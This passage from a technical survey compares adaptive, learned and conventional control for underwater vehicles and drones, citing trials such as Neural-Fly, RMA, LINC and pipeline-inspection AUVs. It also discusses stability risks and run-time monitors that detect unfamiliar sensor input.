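| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 6.1 to 10.9, varying | 28.2 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The last three rows show results in winds beyond those used in training, and the ranking of the controllers stays the same. Most of the improvement over the integral term came from faster adaptation. Learned features reduced the remaining error by 22% to 43%. L1 adaptive control also adapts quickly, but its mean error in the strongest wind was 21.3 centimetres, about the same as the integral term's.

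Cameras on the walls supplied the drone's position in these tests. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a breeze of about 17 kilometres per hour, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres. O'Connell and colleagues note that fast adaptation needs a force measurement with little noise, which is a serious obstacle under water. In *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, Mahesh, Paine and colleagues (2024) write that early adaptive controllers for underwater vehicles beat simpler feedback in test tanks, but the vehicles had no sensor for their horizontal speed through the water. A Doppler log that tracks the seabed does not supply this speed when there is a current.

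Features can also come from a camera. In *MAGIC-VFM*, Lupu, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave a tracked robot features based on images of the ground beside its tracks, so that its correction could change as soon as the terrain did. On a route from flagstones to loose gravel, the robot's typical position error was 6.1 centimetres with the images and 13.0 centimetres with the same adaptive controller but no images. Deep and shallow sand can look alike, so the coefficients still have to correct for differences the camera cannot detect.

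### Inferring the conditions from recent motion

Implicit adaptation extends the method of Fosso and colleagues, whose BlueROV2 policy received running totals of past error and could therefore respond differently to heavy and light vehicles. In implicit adaptation, the controller receives recent states and commands instead.

The best-known example is the four-legged walking robot in *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation) by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021). They trained its policy in two stages, both in simulation. In the first stage, 17 numbers described the true conditions, including friction, payload and motor strength. One network compressed them into eight numbers, which the policy received as an extra input while it learned to walk.

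A real robot has no access to the true conditions, so in the second stage the researchers trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and commands. The simulator supplied the correct values, so this was ordinary supervised learning. The researchers collected the training data while the robot walked using the network's own imperfect estimates, so the data included the stumbles that bad estimates cause. Ross and colleagues proposed the same remedy for imitation learning. On the physical robot, the network updated its estimate ten times a second, and the policy issued 100 commands a second.

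The robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a dirt pile without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail and 80% of trials crossing heaps of cement and pebbles. Its training had included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. Even so, Kumar and colleagues state that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet. Their results are consistent with this if mud and grass affect the legs much as the simulator's rough, slippery ground does. The estimate does not have to identify mud as long as it leads to the right movement.

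Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Dock*, tested whether history helps an underwater vehicle with a payload heavier than any in its training. The study took place entirely in simulation. A BlueROV2 Heavy started at a random point in front of an open box, 0.7 metres on each side, and had to settle inside it. The researchers compared four kinds of policy:

| Policy | Payload in training | Distance of payload from vehicle's centre | Observations supplied |
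|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | None | 1 |
| Small randomisation | 0 to 2.5 kg | Up to 0.1 m | 1 |
| Large randomisation | 0 to 5 kg | Up to 0.3 m | 1 |
| Large randomisation with history | 0 to 5 kg | Up to 0.3 m | 3 |

They trained each kind three times and tested it with payloads of 0, 3.5 and 7 kilograms. The heaviest is more than half the vehicle's own mass of about 12 kilograms.

With no payload or a 3.5-kilogram payload, all four policies reached the dock with similar position errors. With 7 kilograms, large randomisation without history gave the smallest position error, and the policies with history did no better than the plain ones. History helped slightly with orientation, making up for a small loss caused by large randomisation. Chang and colleagues conclude that history gives a marginal improvement over randomisation alone, which fits the orientation results but not the position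 results at 7 kilograms. They recommend starting with a plain policy and adding the other techniques cautiously.

This is weak evidence against history-based policies in general. At CUREE's rate of 20 commands a second, three observations would span only a tenth of a second, compared with half a second for the walking robot. Chang and colleagues also fed the history straight into the policy. When Kumar and colleagues tried that in simulation, the robot walked badly, and they kept the separate estimator. The docking simulator used the box model for drag and assumed that thrusters respond instantly, so it included the effect of payloads on the vehicle's weight and balance but left out other effects that a history might reveal. Chang and colleagues suspect that a payload barely changes the best command in a given position, in which case no method of adaptation would have helped much.

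### Trials in the LINC programme

Learning Introspective Control (LINC) has tested explicit adaptation on physical vehicles. The programme aims to develop software that continually compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model, checks whether the difference threatens stability, and changes the control law if it does.

The first trials used small US Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories as stand-ins for larger vehicles. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (March 2024) reported that the trials succeeded. According to DARPA, one robot with wind-damaged treads turned its body to catch the wind like a sail and finished a climb. DARPA published no performance figures with the article.

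Lupu and colleagues report results from their own team's runs in 2023, in which a person steered a tracked robot by joystick. The adaptive controller estimated only four numbers, which described how commands for forward speed and turning affected the robot's actual forward speed and turning. As the robot drove along a narrow, winding course, the organisers secretly weakened its tracks. With the adaptive controller on, the error was 42% lower in forward speed and 19% lower in turning rate.

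Two features of the test inflate that comparison. The robot took about 2.5 times as long to complete the course with the software on, and slow commands are easier to follow. The researchers also measured the error against the driver's joystick command when the software was off, but against a smoother path from a planner when it was on. A separate indoor test gives a cleaner result. The researchers repeatedly cut the speed of one of the robot's tracks by 70% while it drove a figure of eight, and adaptation reduced the position error from 10.2 centimetres to 7.9, or to 7.0 with camera features.

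LINC moved to the water with a system called FALCON. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Demonstrates AI Enabled Control Systems for Enhanced Maritime Safety* (2026) describes it as a joint project of Boeing's Aurora Flight Sciences and two laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In late 2025 the team had a 1.5-metre uncrewed vessel hold its position beside a 5-metre one, as ships do when they transfer supplies under way. The hazards were wind, thruster failure and simulated suction between the hulls.

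An operator steered by hand in the baseline runs. In AI-assisted mode, the operator still steered while the software compensated for the hazards. In AI-guided mode, the operator set only values such as speed and position. Aurora Flight Sciences reports that the vessel spent 63% of the time in the safe zone under manual control, 82% with AI assistance and 94% with AI guidance. AI guidance reduced the average recovery time after a hazard by 61%. Unmanned Systems Technology reports a 34% reduction for AI assistance.

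These large gains over a human pilot may not come from adaptation. Holding station in a changing wind takes constant small corrections, which an ordinary autopilot might also make better than a person. A fair test of adaptation would compare FALCON with a good controller that does not adapt. The announcements also omit the number of runs, the number of operators, and the recovery times in seconds.

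Mahesh and colleagues, from the same organisations, had already made that comparison in November 2023, on a small twin-hulled boat in the Charles River. They tested a PID controller that had been in use for about seven years, a fixed controller with gains calculated from a model of the boat, and the same fixed controller with an adaptive term added. The adaptive term compared the boat's response with that of an ideal model and adjusted a set of coefficients to reduce the difference. The table gives typical position errors in metres:

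| Disturbance | PID | Fixed, model-based | Fixed plus adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural wind and waves | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Left thruster at half power | 2.54 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Bucket dragged behind | 1.89 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Sail raised | 1.07 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement over PID comes from the fixed controller. Adaptation reduced the error by a quarter when the boat dragged a bucket, made little difference in natural conditions and slightly increased the error after the thruster fault. The fixed controller's integral term can already correct a steady disturbance such as a weak thruster. All the runs took place on one day, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

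The evidence for adaptation looks much stronger in two harder tests. The adaptive controller kept two boats side by side and steered one through a simulated canal 8 metres wide, while PID failed at both tasks. But Mahesh and colleagues did not run the fixed, model-based controller in either test, and it might have succeeded too.

### The stability objection

A controller that changes its own gains can also make them worse. The standard example is the loss of an X-15 rocket plane on 15 November 1967, which killed its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's adaptive control system kept its gain as high as it could without causing a sustained oscillation. After an electrical disturbance, and probably a misread instrument, the plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

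Adams recovered from the spin. But as the plane dived into denser air, where its control surfaces had more effect, the control system began to oscillate and failed to lower its gain. The plane pitched up and down with growing force until it broke apart. A vehicle's swings widen in the same way when it responds more strongly than its controller is tuned for. Adaptation failed in the extreme conditions its advocates most want it to handle, although it did not start the spin.

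In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that the problem went beyond one aircraft. The stability proofs of the time assumed that the designer's model had the right form and only its numbers were unknown. Real vehicles also have small delays and vibrations that the model leaves out, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. The best-known example from their work uses the model

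dv/dt = −v + 2u

where v is the vehicle's response and u the command. With the feedback u = −kv, this becomes dv/dt = −(1 + 2k)v, and any disturbance dies away however large k is. In the example, the real system also has a lag of about 0.13 seconds between command and effect, similar to the thruster delay of the BlueBoat. With the lag, the system becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17.

A fixed controller with k at 5 would stay well below that limit. The simplest adaptive schemes, however, raise the gain for as long as they detect an error:

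dk/dt = γv²

Since v² is never negative, sensor noise raises the gain as well. If γ is 1 and noise keeps the average of v² at 0.01, k climbs from 5 to 17 in 20 minutes even though nothing is wrong with the vehicle. Rohrs and colleagues found that small, persistent disturbances could cause this drift, and that rapidly changing commands could also make the system unstable by exciting dynamics missing from the model.

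Adaptation also needs motion varied enough to distinguish between possible causes of a change, which control engineers call persistent excitation. Suppose an AUV meets 3 newtons of extra resistance at a steady 0.5 metres per second. Either a constant force of 3 newtons or drag of 12v², where v is the speed, would explain it. At 1 metre per second, the constant force would still be 3 newtons, but the drag would be 12 newtons. The vehicle can tell them apart only by changing speed, which would spoil a survey with synthetic aperture sonar.

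### Modern replies and their limits

Engineers have several ways to stop the drift. A dead zone halts adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise. Projection keeps each coefficient within a permitted range. Leakage, the −λâ term in Neural-Fly, pulls the coefficients back towards their starting values. Mahesh and colleagues used a dead zone and projection on their boat.

Each safeguard reduces adaptation somewhat. In Rohrs's example, a cap of 10 on k would prevent the instability, but the designer has to know roughly where the limit lies. A cap on the coefficients also restricts how large a fault the vehicle can correct, and a dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected.

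Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe most earlier replies to Rohrs as qualitative or valid only near one operating point, and say that many needed persistent excitation. They prove that projection keeps the whole system bounded for any command, given a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Their proof covers systems with a single state, such as speed along one axis, but an AUV moves along and rotates about three axes. A bounded error can also be large enough for the vehicle to hit a reef.

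O'Connell and colleagues prove a more practical result for Neural-Fly, which does not require persistent excitation. The position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the highest value over time of

C1‖d‖ + C2‖ε‖ + C3(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)

where d is the part of the force that the features cannot represent, ε is the noise in the force measurement, and the Cs are constants that depend on the vehicle and its controller. The last term grows with the strength of the wind and the speed at which it changes. The guarantee is therefore loose when the learned features fit a new condition badly. The theorem also treats the commanded force as immediate, while the real drone had delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds in its computing and communications alone. It does not directly rule out the kind of instability that Rohrs described.

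Actuator limits cause a further problem. Once a rudder reaches its stop, the error persists however large the command, and a simple update rule keeps raising the controller's coefficients. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) modifies the rule to account for these limits. In its simulations of an unstable hypersonic aircraft, the modified controller followed its commands, while a fixed controller and a standard adaptive one responded unacceptably.

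Aircraft can deliberately make movements that help the controller learn, if the mission allows it. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flights in NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, which builds a model of an aircraft while it flies. In early flights, a pilot kept the aircraft steady while the software added small test movements to the controls. In later flights, the software had to learn and control at the same time, starting from a model of a stable aircraft when the real one was unstable. The software quickly detected the instability and changed its gain to compensate. An aircraft high above the ground has some room for errors while the software learns, but an AUV beside a harbour wall does not.

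History-based policies avoid part of the objection because their weights stay fixed, so no gain can drift upwards for 20 minutes. They still form a feedback loop, because each command changes the history that determines the next one, and the walking robot succeeded without a stability proof. If the vehicle meets a condition unlike any in training, the policy's estimate may be wrong with no outward sign. Some designers therefore retrain the policy between missions or add a monitor that can switch to a simpler controller.

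Adaptive control has a long history, but Mahesh and colleagues found few reports of its use on marine vehicles in open water and say commercial operators have not widely adopted it. Their own boat had a conventional controller that worked on its own, so the adaptive term only had to correct the remaining error.

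## The view that conventional control should do most of the work

Engineers who favour conventional control would give learning the supporting role that adaptation had on the Charles River boat. A controller they can analyse would handle most changes, and the trained part would handle only what that controller does badly.

A small learned part is easier to train. A PID loop already pushes a displaced vehicle back towards its target, so a policy that works with one does not have to learn this by trial and error. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) adds that learning a controller's settings is a more compact problem than learning the forces themselves. Chaffre (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Sim-to-Real Transfer for Adaptive Control of AUV*, uses conventional control for the known dynamics and learning for a current that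 the vehicle cannot measure.

### Where the learned part sits

The policy can go in three places:

- It can set the gains of a conventional controller: sensors → policy → gains → PID controller → thrusters.
- It can add a bounded correction: sensors → PID controller → command + limited correction from the policy → thrusters.
- It can issue high-level commands: sensors → policy → heading, depth and speed → the vehicle's own inner loop → fins and thrusters.

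Each arrangement limits the harm from a bad output in a different way. Suppose a conventional controller holds depth with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, and a learned policy may add at most 5 newtons. If the policy fails and pushes upwards with the full 5 newtons, the vehicle rises 5 centimetres. The limit also restricts a policy that works. In the earlier buoyancy example, it could cancel only 5 of the 7.1 newtons of extra lift, and the conventional controller would have to handle the rest. The 5-centimetre figure assumes a constant push. A push that alternates in time with the vehicle's own bobbing could move it much further.

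Limiting the gains prevents the most violent responses, but the vehicle may still respond too weakly or too strongly. An inner loop keeps the vehicle steady as it follows the policy's high-level commands, but it will also follow a commanded heading that leads into a harbour wall.

### Setting the gains

Chaffre, Wheare and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance*, trained a policy to tune a PID controller continuously. For each of the vehicle's six axes, the policy chooses three positive numbers, τ1, τ2 and τ3, and fixed formulas convert them into gains:

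Kp = (τ1 + τ2 + τ3) ÷ (τ1τ2τ3)

Ki = 1 ÷ (τ1τ2τ3)

Kd = (τ1τ2 + τ1τ3 + τ2τ3) ÷ (τ1τ2τ3)

If all three are 1, the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 3, 1 and 3. If all three are 0.5, the gains are 12, 8 and 6, so smaller values strengthen the proportional and integral terms more than the derivative term.

The formulas rule out many bad choices. For an idealised vehicle that accelerates in exact proportion to its command, any fixed set of positive values gives a stable controller. But a real vehicle has drag and thruster delay, and the policy keeps changing the values. Switching between settings that are each stable can make a controller unstable. In *PID Tuning using Cross-Entropy Deep Learning*, Kohler, Clement and colleagues (2022) tested the stability of a similar controller. According to Chaffre's team, which shares members with theirs, the vehicle's motion was about as stable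 as under a conventional adaptive controller, but the controller's parameters behaved very differently.

Chaffre and colleagues trained their policy in simulation for 2.5 million steps, which took about four hours. The simulated vehicle's mass, added mass and drag came from earlier publications on the BlueROV and a related vehicle, and the team describes the model as suboptimal. Each training episode had an equal chance of no current, a constant current or a current that changed partway through. The policy's inputs were the vehicle's motion, errors and previous settings at two successive steps. From these it could detect that something was pushing the vehicle, although the current itself was not an input.

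For the physical test, the team put a modified BlueROV2 Heavy in an indoor tank, with an underwater camera to track it. Two fixed thrusters, each producing about 8 newtons, created a current. The vehicle had to hold nine positions, all within half a metre of the centre, for about 45 seconds each. The team ran ten trials with each controller, with and without the current. The rival was a PID controller with the same structure but fixed gains, which engineers had calculated from a model of the vehicle. The table gives the root-mean-square error averaged over the nine positions:

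| Condition | Fixed gains | Learned gains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current | 0.127 | 0.054 | 2.35 |
| Current | 0.364 | 0.098 | 3.72 |

The reported threefold gain in "control performance" refers to these ratios. Performance here means how closely the vehicle kept to its targets, measured as a distance that combines position in metres with heading in radians. The gain does not mean the vehicle could withstand a current three times as strong. The learned controller also used 9% to 15% more control effort, which the team treats as a measure of energy use.

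The learned controller's advantage depends heavily on the controller it is compared with. With the current on, the fixed controller failed to stabilise the vehicle, although a PID controller's integral term should eventually cancel a steady push if the thrusters are strong enough. Chaffre and colleagues call the fixed controller optimal, but only in the sense used in robust control theory, where engineers calculate gains from a model and allow for errors in it. They think the learned policy did better partly by raising the integral gain. An engineer who retuned the fixed gains with the current on might have got some of the same improvement.

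A controller can adjust its gains during a mission without using a policy trained in simulation. *An adaptive controller for autonomous underwater vehicles* (2015) described a controller for the Nessie VII AUV that set its gains from position and velocity errors, and reported that it saved energy. Chaffre's team did not compare their method with another adaptive controller, so their trial is good evidence for changing the gains but does not show that reinforcement learning is the best way to change them.

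### Adding a bounded correction

Residual reinforcement learning runs a policy alongside a conventional controller and adds the two outputs:

command = conventional command + learned correction

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) proposed adding a learned correction to a conventional controller for tasks in which conventional feedback easily controls the robot's own motion but friction and contact with objects are hard to model. In *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), Silver, Allen and colleagues used learned corrections to improve existing controllers in six simulated manipulation tasks, which included noisy sensors and badly calibrated controllers.

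*ProxFly* (Zhang, Zhang and Mueller, 2024) tested a learned correction to a conventional controller on real drones. When one drone flies above another, its downwash pushes the lower drone down and makes its propellers less effective. A conventional controller on the lower drone commanded thrust and turning rates, and a learned policy corrected both 50 times a second. The policy was trained in 15 minutes of simulation with random forces, masses and propeller strengths. With the drones half a metre apart, the correction reduced the average position error from 15.1 to 10.7 centimetres, or 29%. A conventional controller with a detailed model of the downwash did slightly better, at 9.8 centimetres, but it needed the other drone's position.

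The correction also made the commands oscillate rapidly, which could overheat the motors. Its limit was loose as well. The policy could change the thrust by up to 10 newtons per kilogram of the drone's mass, slightly more than the 9.8 needed to hover, so its largest downward correction could have cancelled all the lift. Limiting a policy's corrections makes it safe only if the conventional controller can cope with the largest correction allowed.

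Designers can add a separate safeguard that blocks corrections likely to cause instability. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* builds on work in which such a safeguard intervened up to about 70% of the time on robot arms with many joints. At that rate, the safeguard determines much of the robot's behaviour and the learned policy contributes little.

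*EasyUUV* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction one level higher in an underwater vehicle. Its policy issues bounded corrections for roll, pitch, yaw and depth, and a conventional controller with an adaptive term turns them into thruster commands. In a tank, the policy reduced the average combined angle error from 0.38 to 0.24 radians in one test and from 0.29 to 0.24 in another. The vehicle also followed its commands closely in waves at sea, but the team reported no sea run without the policy.

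Their simulations show that a conventional layer does not compensate for every change. The researchers altered the vehicle's volume to make it 5% more or less dense. The mean squared error rose from 0.005 to about 0.034 with a policy trained without randomisation, but only to about 0.009 when training included slight randomisation. The adaptive inner loop was the same in both cases, so the policy above it still needed varied training.

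### Commanding an inner loop

The level at which a policy gives commands can matter more than how it was trained. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, trained policies with the same network and inputs to command a drone at three levels. One kind set the thrust of each rotor. Another set the total thrust and the turning rates, leaving an inner loop to work out the rotor thrusts. The last set only velocity and yaw rate, with a full conventional controller beneath it. The researchers then tested the policies in a simulator that matched their training and in a more realistic one with an added delay. The table gives the average position error in centimetres:

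| Flight | Rotor thrusts | Total thrust and turning rates | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, matching simulator | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Hover, realistic simulator | 11.3 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Fastest course, matching simulator | 9.2 | 12.3 | 197.9 |
| Fastest course, realistic simulator | Crash | 14.9 | 176.7 |

Direct control of the rotors gave the best result on the fastest course when the simulator was exactly right, but it performed badly when the simulator was inaccurate. Velocity commands tolerated the inaccuracy but could not make full use of the drone's agility. Turning-rate commands tolerated it and still allowed agile flight, because the inner loop corrects the drone's rotation using gyroscope readings.

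The inner loop helped model predictive control as well as the learned policies. Model predictive control crashed on two fast courses when it commanded the rotors directly, but on neither when it used the inner loop. On the real drone, a delay of 60 milliseconds made the rotor-thrust policies unusable, while the turning-rate policies flew at more than 45 kilometres per hour. Model predictive control with the same inner loop was more accurate than the turning-rate policies on all seven real flights.

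An inner loop may also let one policy control different vehicles. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, tested this in simulated air combat at long range. Their policy chooses changes in heading, altitude and speed, and decides when to fire. A conventional flight controller with settings for each aircraft type moves the control surfaces and throttle. Sun and Tan trained a policy only on the F-16, froze it, and had it fly four other aircraft against a scripted opponent, in 960 engagements per aircraft. They repeated the test with the F-16's controller settings on every aircraft. The table gives the percentage of engagements won, with the results of a scripted pilot for comparison:

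| Aircraft | Policy, aircraft's own settings | Policy, F-16 settings | Scripted pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 8.8 |
| Mean | 45.5 | 13.21 | 17.1 |

The policy was identical in both tests, so the difference in results comes from the inner loop. Matching settings had little effect on the F-4N but decided the outcome on the F-22. The 80% win rate on the F-22 is partly due to the aircraft, since the scripted pilot also did best in it.

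Training on more aircraft did not remove the need for the right settings. A second policy, trained on all five types, won 77% of its engagements in the F-22 with the aircraft's own settings and 0.3% with the F-16's. But that policy may never have trained with mismatched settings, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether randomising them would have helped.

All of this was simulated, with simplified radar and missiles. Only the archived averages survive, not the records of individual engagements. With 960 engagements per aircraft, luck in the engagements cannot explain the large differences, but the averages do not show whether another policy trained the same way would have transferred as well. The equivalent for an undersea fleet would be one policy that sends heading, depth and speed commands to several types of AUV.

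### Poor tuning and lost performance

The F-22 result also shows the weakness of this approach, which is that an inner loop tuned for one vehicle or condition can make an otherwise effective policy fail. Xie and colleagues simulated a vehicle with twice the mass and five times the drag. Even after they tripled the inner loop's gains, the error was about three times that of the original vehicle.

A large language model also adjusted the gains during operation. In a tank test with disturbances, two adjustments reduced the mean squared yaw error by 78%. But the model ran in the cloud, so an AUV out of contact with the surface could not use it, and its responses took 5.6 seconds on average.

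Standard PID control also has limits. *Input-Constrained Active Disturbance Rejection Control for AUVs* (2026) reports a tank test in which PID left a BlueROV2 Heavy about 10 centimetres off target in still water, mainly because the thrusters do not respond to very small commands. In waves, PID fell further behind the paper's own controller, which estimates and cancels disturbances without learning. *Aquaculture field robotics* (2024) reports that PID could not control a vehicle's speed well enough in the wave zone at fish farms, so engineers turned to adaptive and sliding-mode controllers. Both cases suggest that a better conventional controller can sometimes solve the problem without a learned policy.

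A well-tuned conventional layer can still limit performance. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two conventional systems that plan a drone's path and then follow it. On a real drone at full speed, the policy completed 85% of its runs, while the conventional systems completed 50% and 0%. Earlier researchers had made the same conventional systems reliable by slowing them to lap times of 5.8 and 6.1 seconds. The policy averaged 5.35 seconds, about 8% to 13% faster than the slowed versions.

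The advantage came from the training objective. A policy trained to follow the planned trajectory tracked it less accurately than model predictive control did. A policy rewarded for progress through the gates kept a larger margin for error and passed every gate, even in a more realistic simulator. This is an argument against making a policy follow a fixed plan, but it does not rule out an inner loop beneath the policy.

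*Race to Recovery* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning now outperforms both expert humans and model predictive control in racing and drifting, where vehicles operate at the limit of their handling. Most survey AUVs stay well below that limit, so they have less to gain from reinforcement learning. A vehicle working against a strong current with a damaged thruster may need all its remaining thrust, so a policy that can coordinate the remaining thrusters could help more in that case.

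End-to-end policies, which command the thrusters directly, have beaten PID or model predictive control in several tank and pool trials, and the developer does not have to tune a separate inner loop. But the conventional controllers in these comparisons were often weak. Tunçay and colleagues say they did not try to find the best settings for each controller. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* notes that researchers rarely test a learned underwater policy against a conventional controller built from the same model of the vehicle.

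The hybrid trials have a similar gap, because neither Chaffre and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues ran an end-to-end policy on the same vehicle. Chaffre's team argues that a policy transfers more easily when it learns how to adjust a controller than when it learns one vehicle's dynamics. That is plausible, but their trial did not test it. The closest direct comparison, by Kaufmann and colleagues, favours limiting conventional control to fast rotation and leaving the rest to the policy. The best division of work could be different for an AUV, because water slows the vehicle's motion and thrusters add delay.

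## The view that the vehicle should detect unfamiliar conditions and hand over

Dividing the work differently between learned and conventional control cannot help a vehicle that lacks the thrust or information its task needs. In a murky harbour, for example, a camera receives almost no light from a wall a few metres away. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, simulated a BlueROV2 whose software diagnosed weak thrusters and adjusted the others to compensate. When a rear thruster fell to 41% of normal strength, the software identified the fault within about two seconds, but in every run the vehicle still failed to finish its course.

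Supporters of run-time assurance therefore want a separate monitor that can take control away from a learned component. The component cannot reliably signal its own errors, because neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They add that a monitor should be simple, so that engineers can make it highly reliable.

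### The switching cycle

The simulated BlueROV2 uses run-time assurance while it follows a pipe. A neural network marks the pipe in each side-scan sonar image, and a monitor scores how much the images differ from the network's training data. When the score starts to rise, the mission software slows the vehicle to its minimum forward speed. If the score keeps rising, the software stops using the network's estimates of the pipe's position. Once the score returns to normal, the software resumes using the estimates and orders full speed.

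The decision rule has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an AUV approaches a wall at v metres per second, the monitor takes t seconds to raise the alarm, and the backup controller then slows the vehicle by a metres per second every second. The vehicle needs a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

If t is 2 seconds and a is 0.25 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 7.5 metres at 1.5 metres per second but 1.5 metres at 0.5 metres per second. Slowing down at the first sign of trouble, as the BlueROV2 does, gives the monitor time to gather more evidence.

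The vehicle also needs a rule for returning control to the learned component. If the same score triggers both the handover and the return, small fluctuations around that score can switch control back and forth. A designer can prevent this by requiring a clearly lower score, or a waiting period, before the learned component resumes.

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of the trusted parts. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes an AUV for underwater maintenance with a safety component called the Last Response Engine, which enforces limits meant to prevent collisions. A computer-checked proof shows that the model of this component never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state where it can do nothing more. The proof does not cover whether the component detects a coming collision in time.

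### Fallback actions under water

Many vehicles have an obvious safe state. In a live test that DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes, the software on a taxiing aircraft detected that something was obscuring the camera, and it stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume. A submerged vehicle out of contact has no equally safe choice:

| Fallback | Physical risk | Military objection |
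|---|---|---|
| Surface | Collision with a ship, or ice overhead | Others can see, track or capture the vehicle |
| Hold depth or circle | Battery drains and position error grows | The vehicle stays in a defended area and cannot report |
| Abort and return home | The route depends on navigation or thrusters that may be faulty | The search stays unfinished, and the track may reveal the launch point |

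Surfacing suits most civilian missions because it restores satellite positioning and radio contact. The BlueROV2 software surfaces the vehicle when the battery is low or a sensor fails. If the vehicle strays too far, the software sends it home. If the pipe has been missing for 120 seconds, the vehicle circles until the pipe reappears. The low-battery response overrides all the others. In *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024), a vehicle that loses the pipe instead searches until a timer runs out, then goes to the last place it detected the pipe.

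Even surfacing can fail. The BlueROV2 has two vertical thrusters. When one weakens, its software does not reduce the other to match, because the vehicle might then lack the thrust to surface. Holding depth is also harder for a torpedo-shaped AUV, which has to keep moving to steer.

The best fallback depends on what has gone wrong. Returning home is reasonable when the sonar images are strange, because navigation may still work, but it is risky when a velocity sensor is faulty. On a covert mission, somebody has to decide before launch whether losing the vehicle would be worse than having it discovered, because the crew may be unable to reach it later.

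### Inductive conformal detection

A monitor needs some measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Inductive conformal detection provides one, with a proven limit on false alarms when its assumptions hold. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides familiar data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. A network learns from the training set to give each image a strangeness score. It may, for example, compress and rebuild the image, which usually works well for familiar images and badly for strange ones, so the error in the rebuilt image can serve as the score.
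3. The developer scores every calibration image and stores the results.
4. In use, the monitor scores each new image and compares it with the stored scores.

Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, give the comparison as a p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one + 1) ÷ (number of calibration scores + 1)

If there are 199 calibration scores and 3 of them are at least as large as the new image's score, p is 4 ÷ 200, or 0.02. When the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, and all are independent, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 200. An ordinary image therefore has at most a 2% chance of a p-value of 0.02 or lower.

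An alarm that sounds at every p-value of 0.02 or less would still be useless on a vehicle that processes 20 images a second, because it would go off about 24 times a minute in ordinary conditions.

### Evidence from successive frames

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combine p-values so that a run of low ones counts for much more than a single one. In a simplified version of their method, the monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it at each frame by

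0.5 ÷ √p

A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the total by 3.5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. In familiar conditions the factor averages no more than 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. If the p-values are independent, the chance that the total ever reaches a level L by luck is at most 1 ÷ L. The table shows what a stricter alarm level costs when every frame has a p-value of 0.02:

| Alarm level | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Frames before a true alarm |
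|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 10% | 2 |
| 100 | At most 1% | 4 |
| 10,000 | At most 0.01% | 8 |

Each camera frame looks much like the one before, so successive frames are not independent. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that this would make the total climb even in familiar conditions. One of their detectors therefore counts only the most recent frames, which loses the strict guarantee. They chose the alarm levels by experiment.

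They tested the detectors in a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour had to brake for a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, using a network that estimated the distance from camera images. The network had trained on light rain, and in 92 of 200 runs the simulated rain became heavier than that. In one such run, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the cars collided. The detector that counts recent frames raised the alarm in all 92 runs, with these results:

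| Frames counted | Alarm level (logarithm) | False alarms in 108 familiar runs | Average delay in frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.8 |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.3 |

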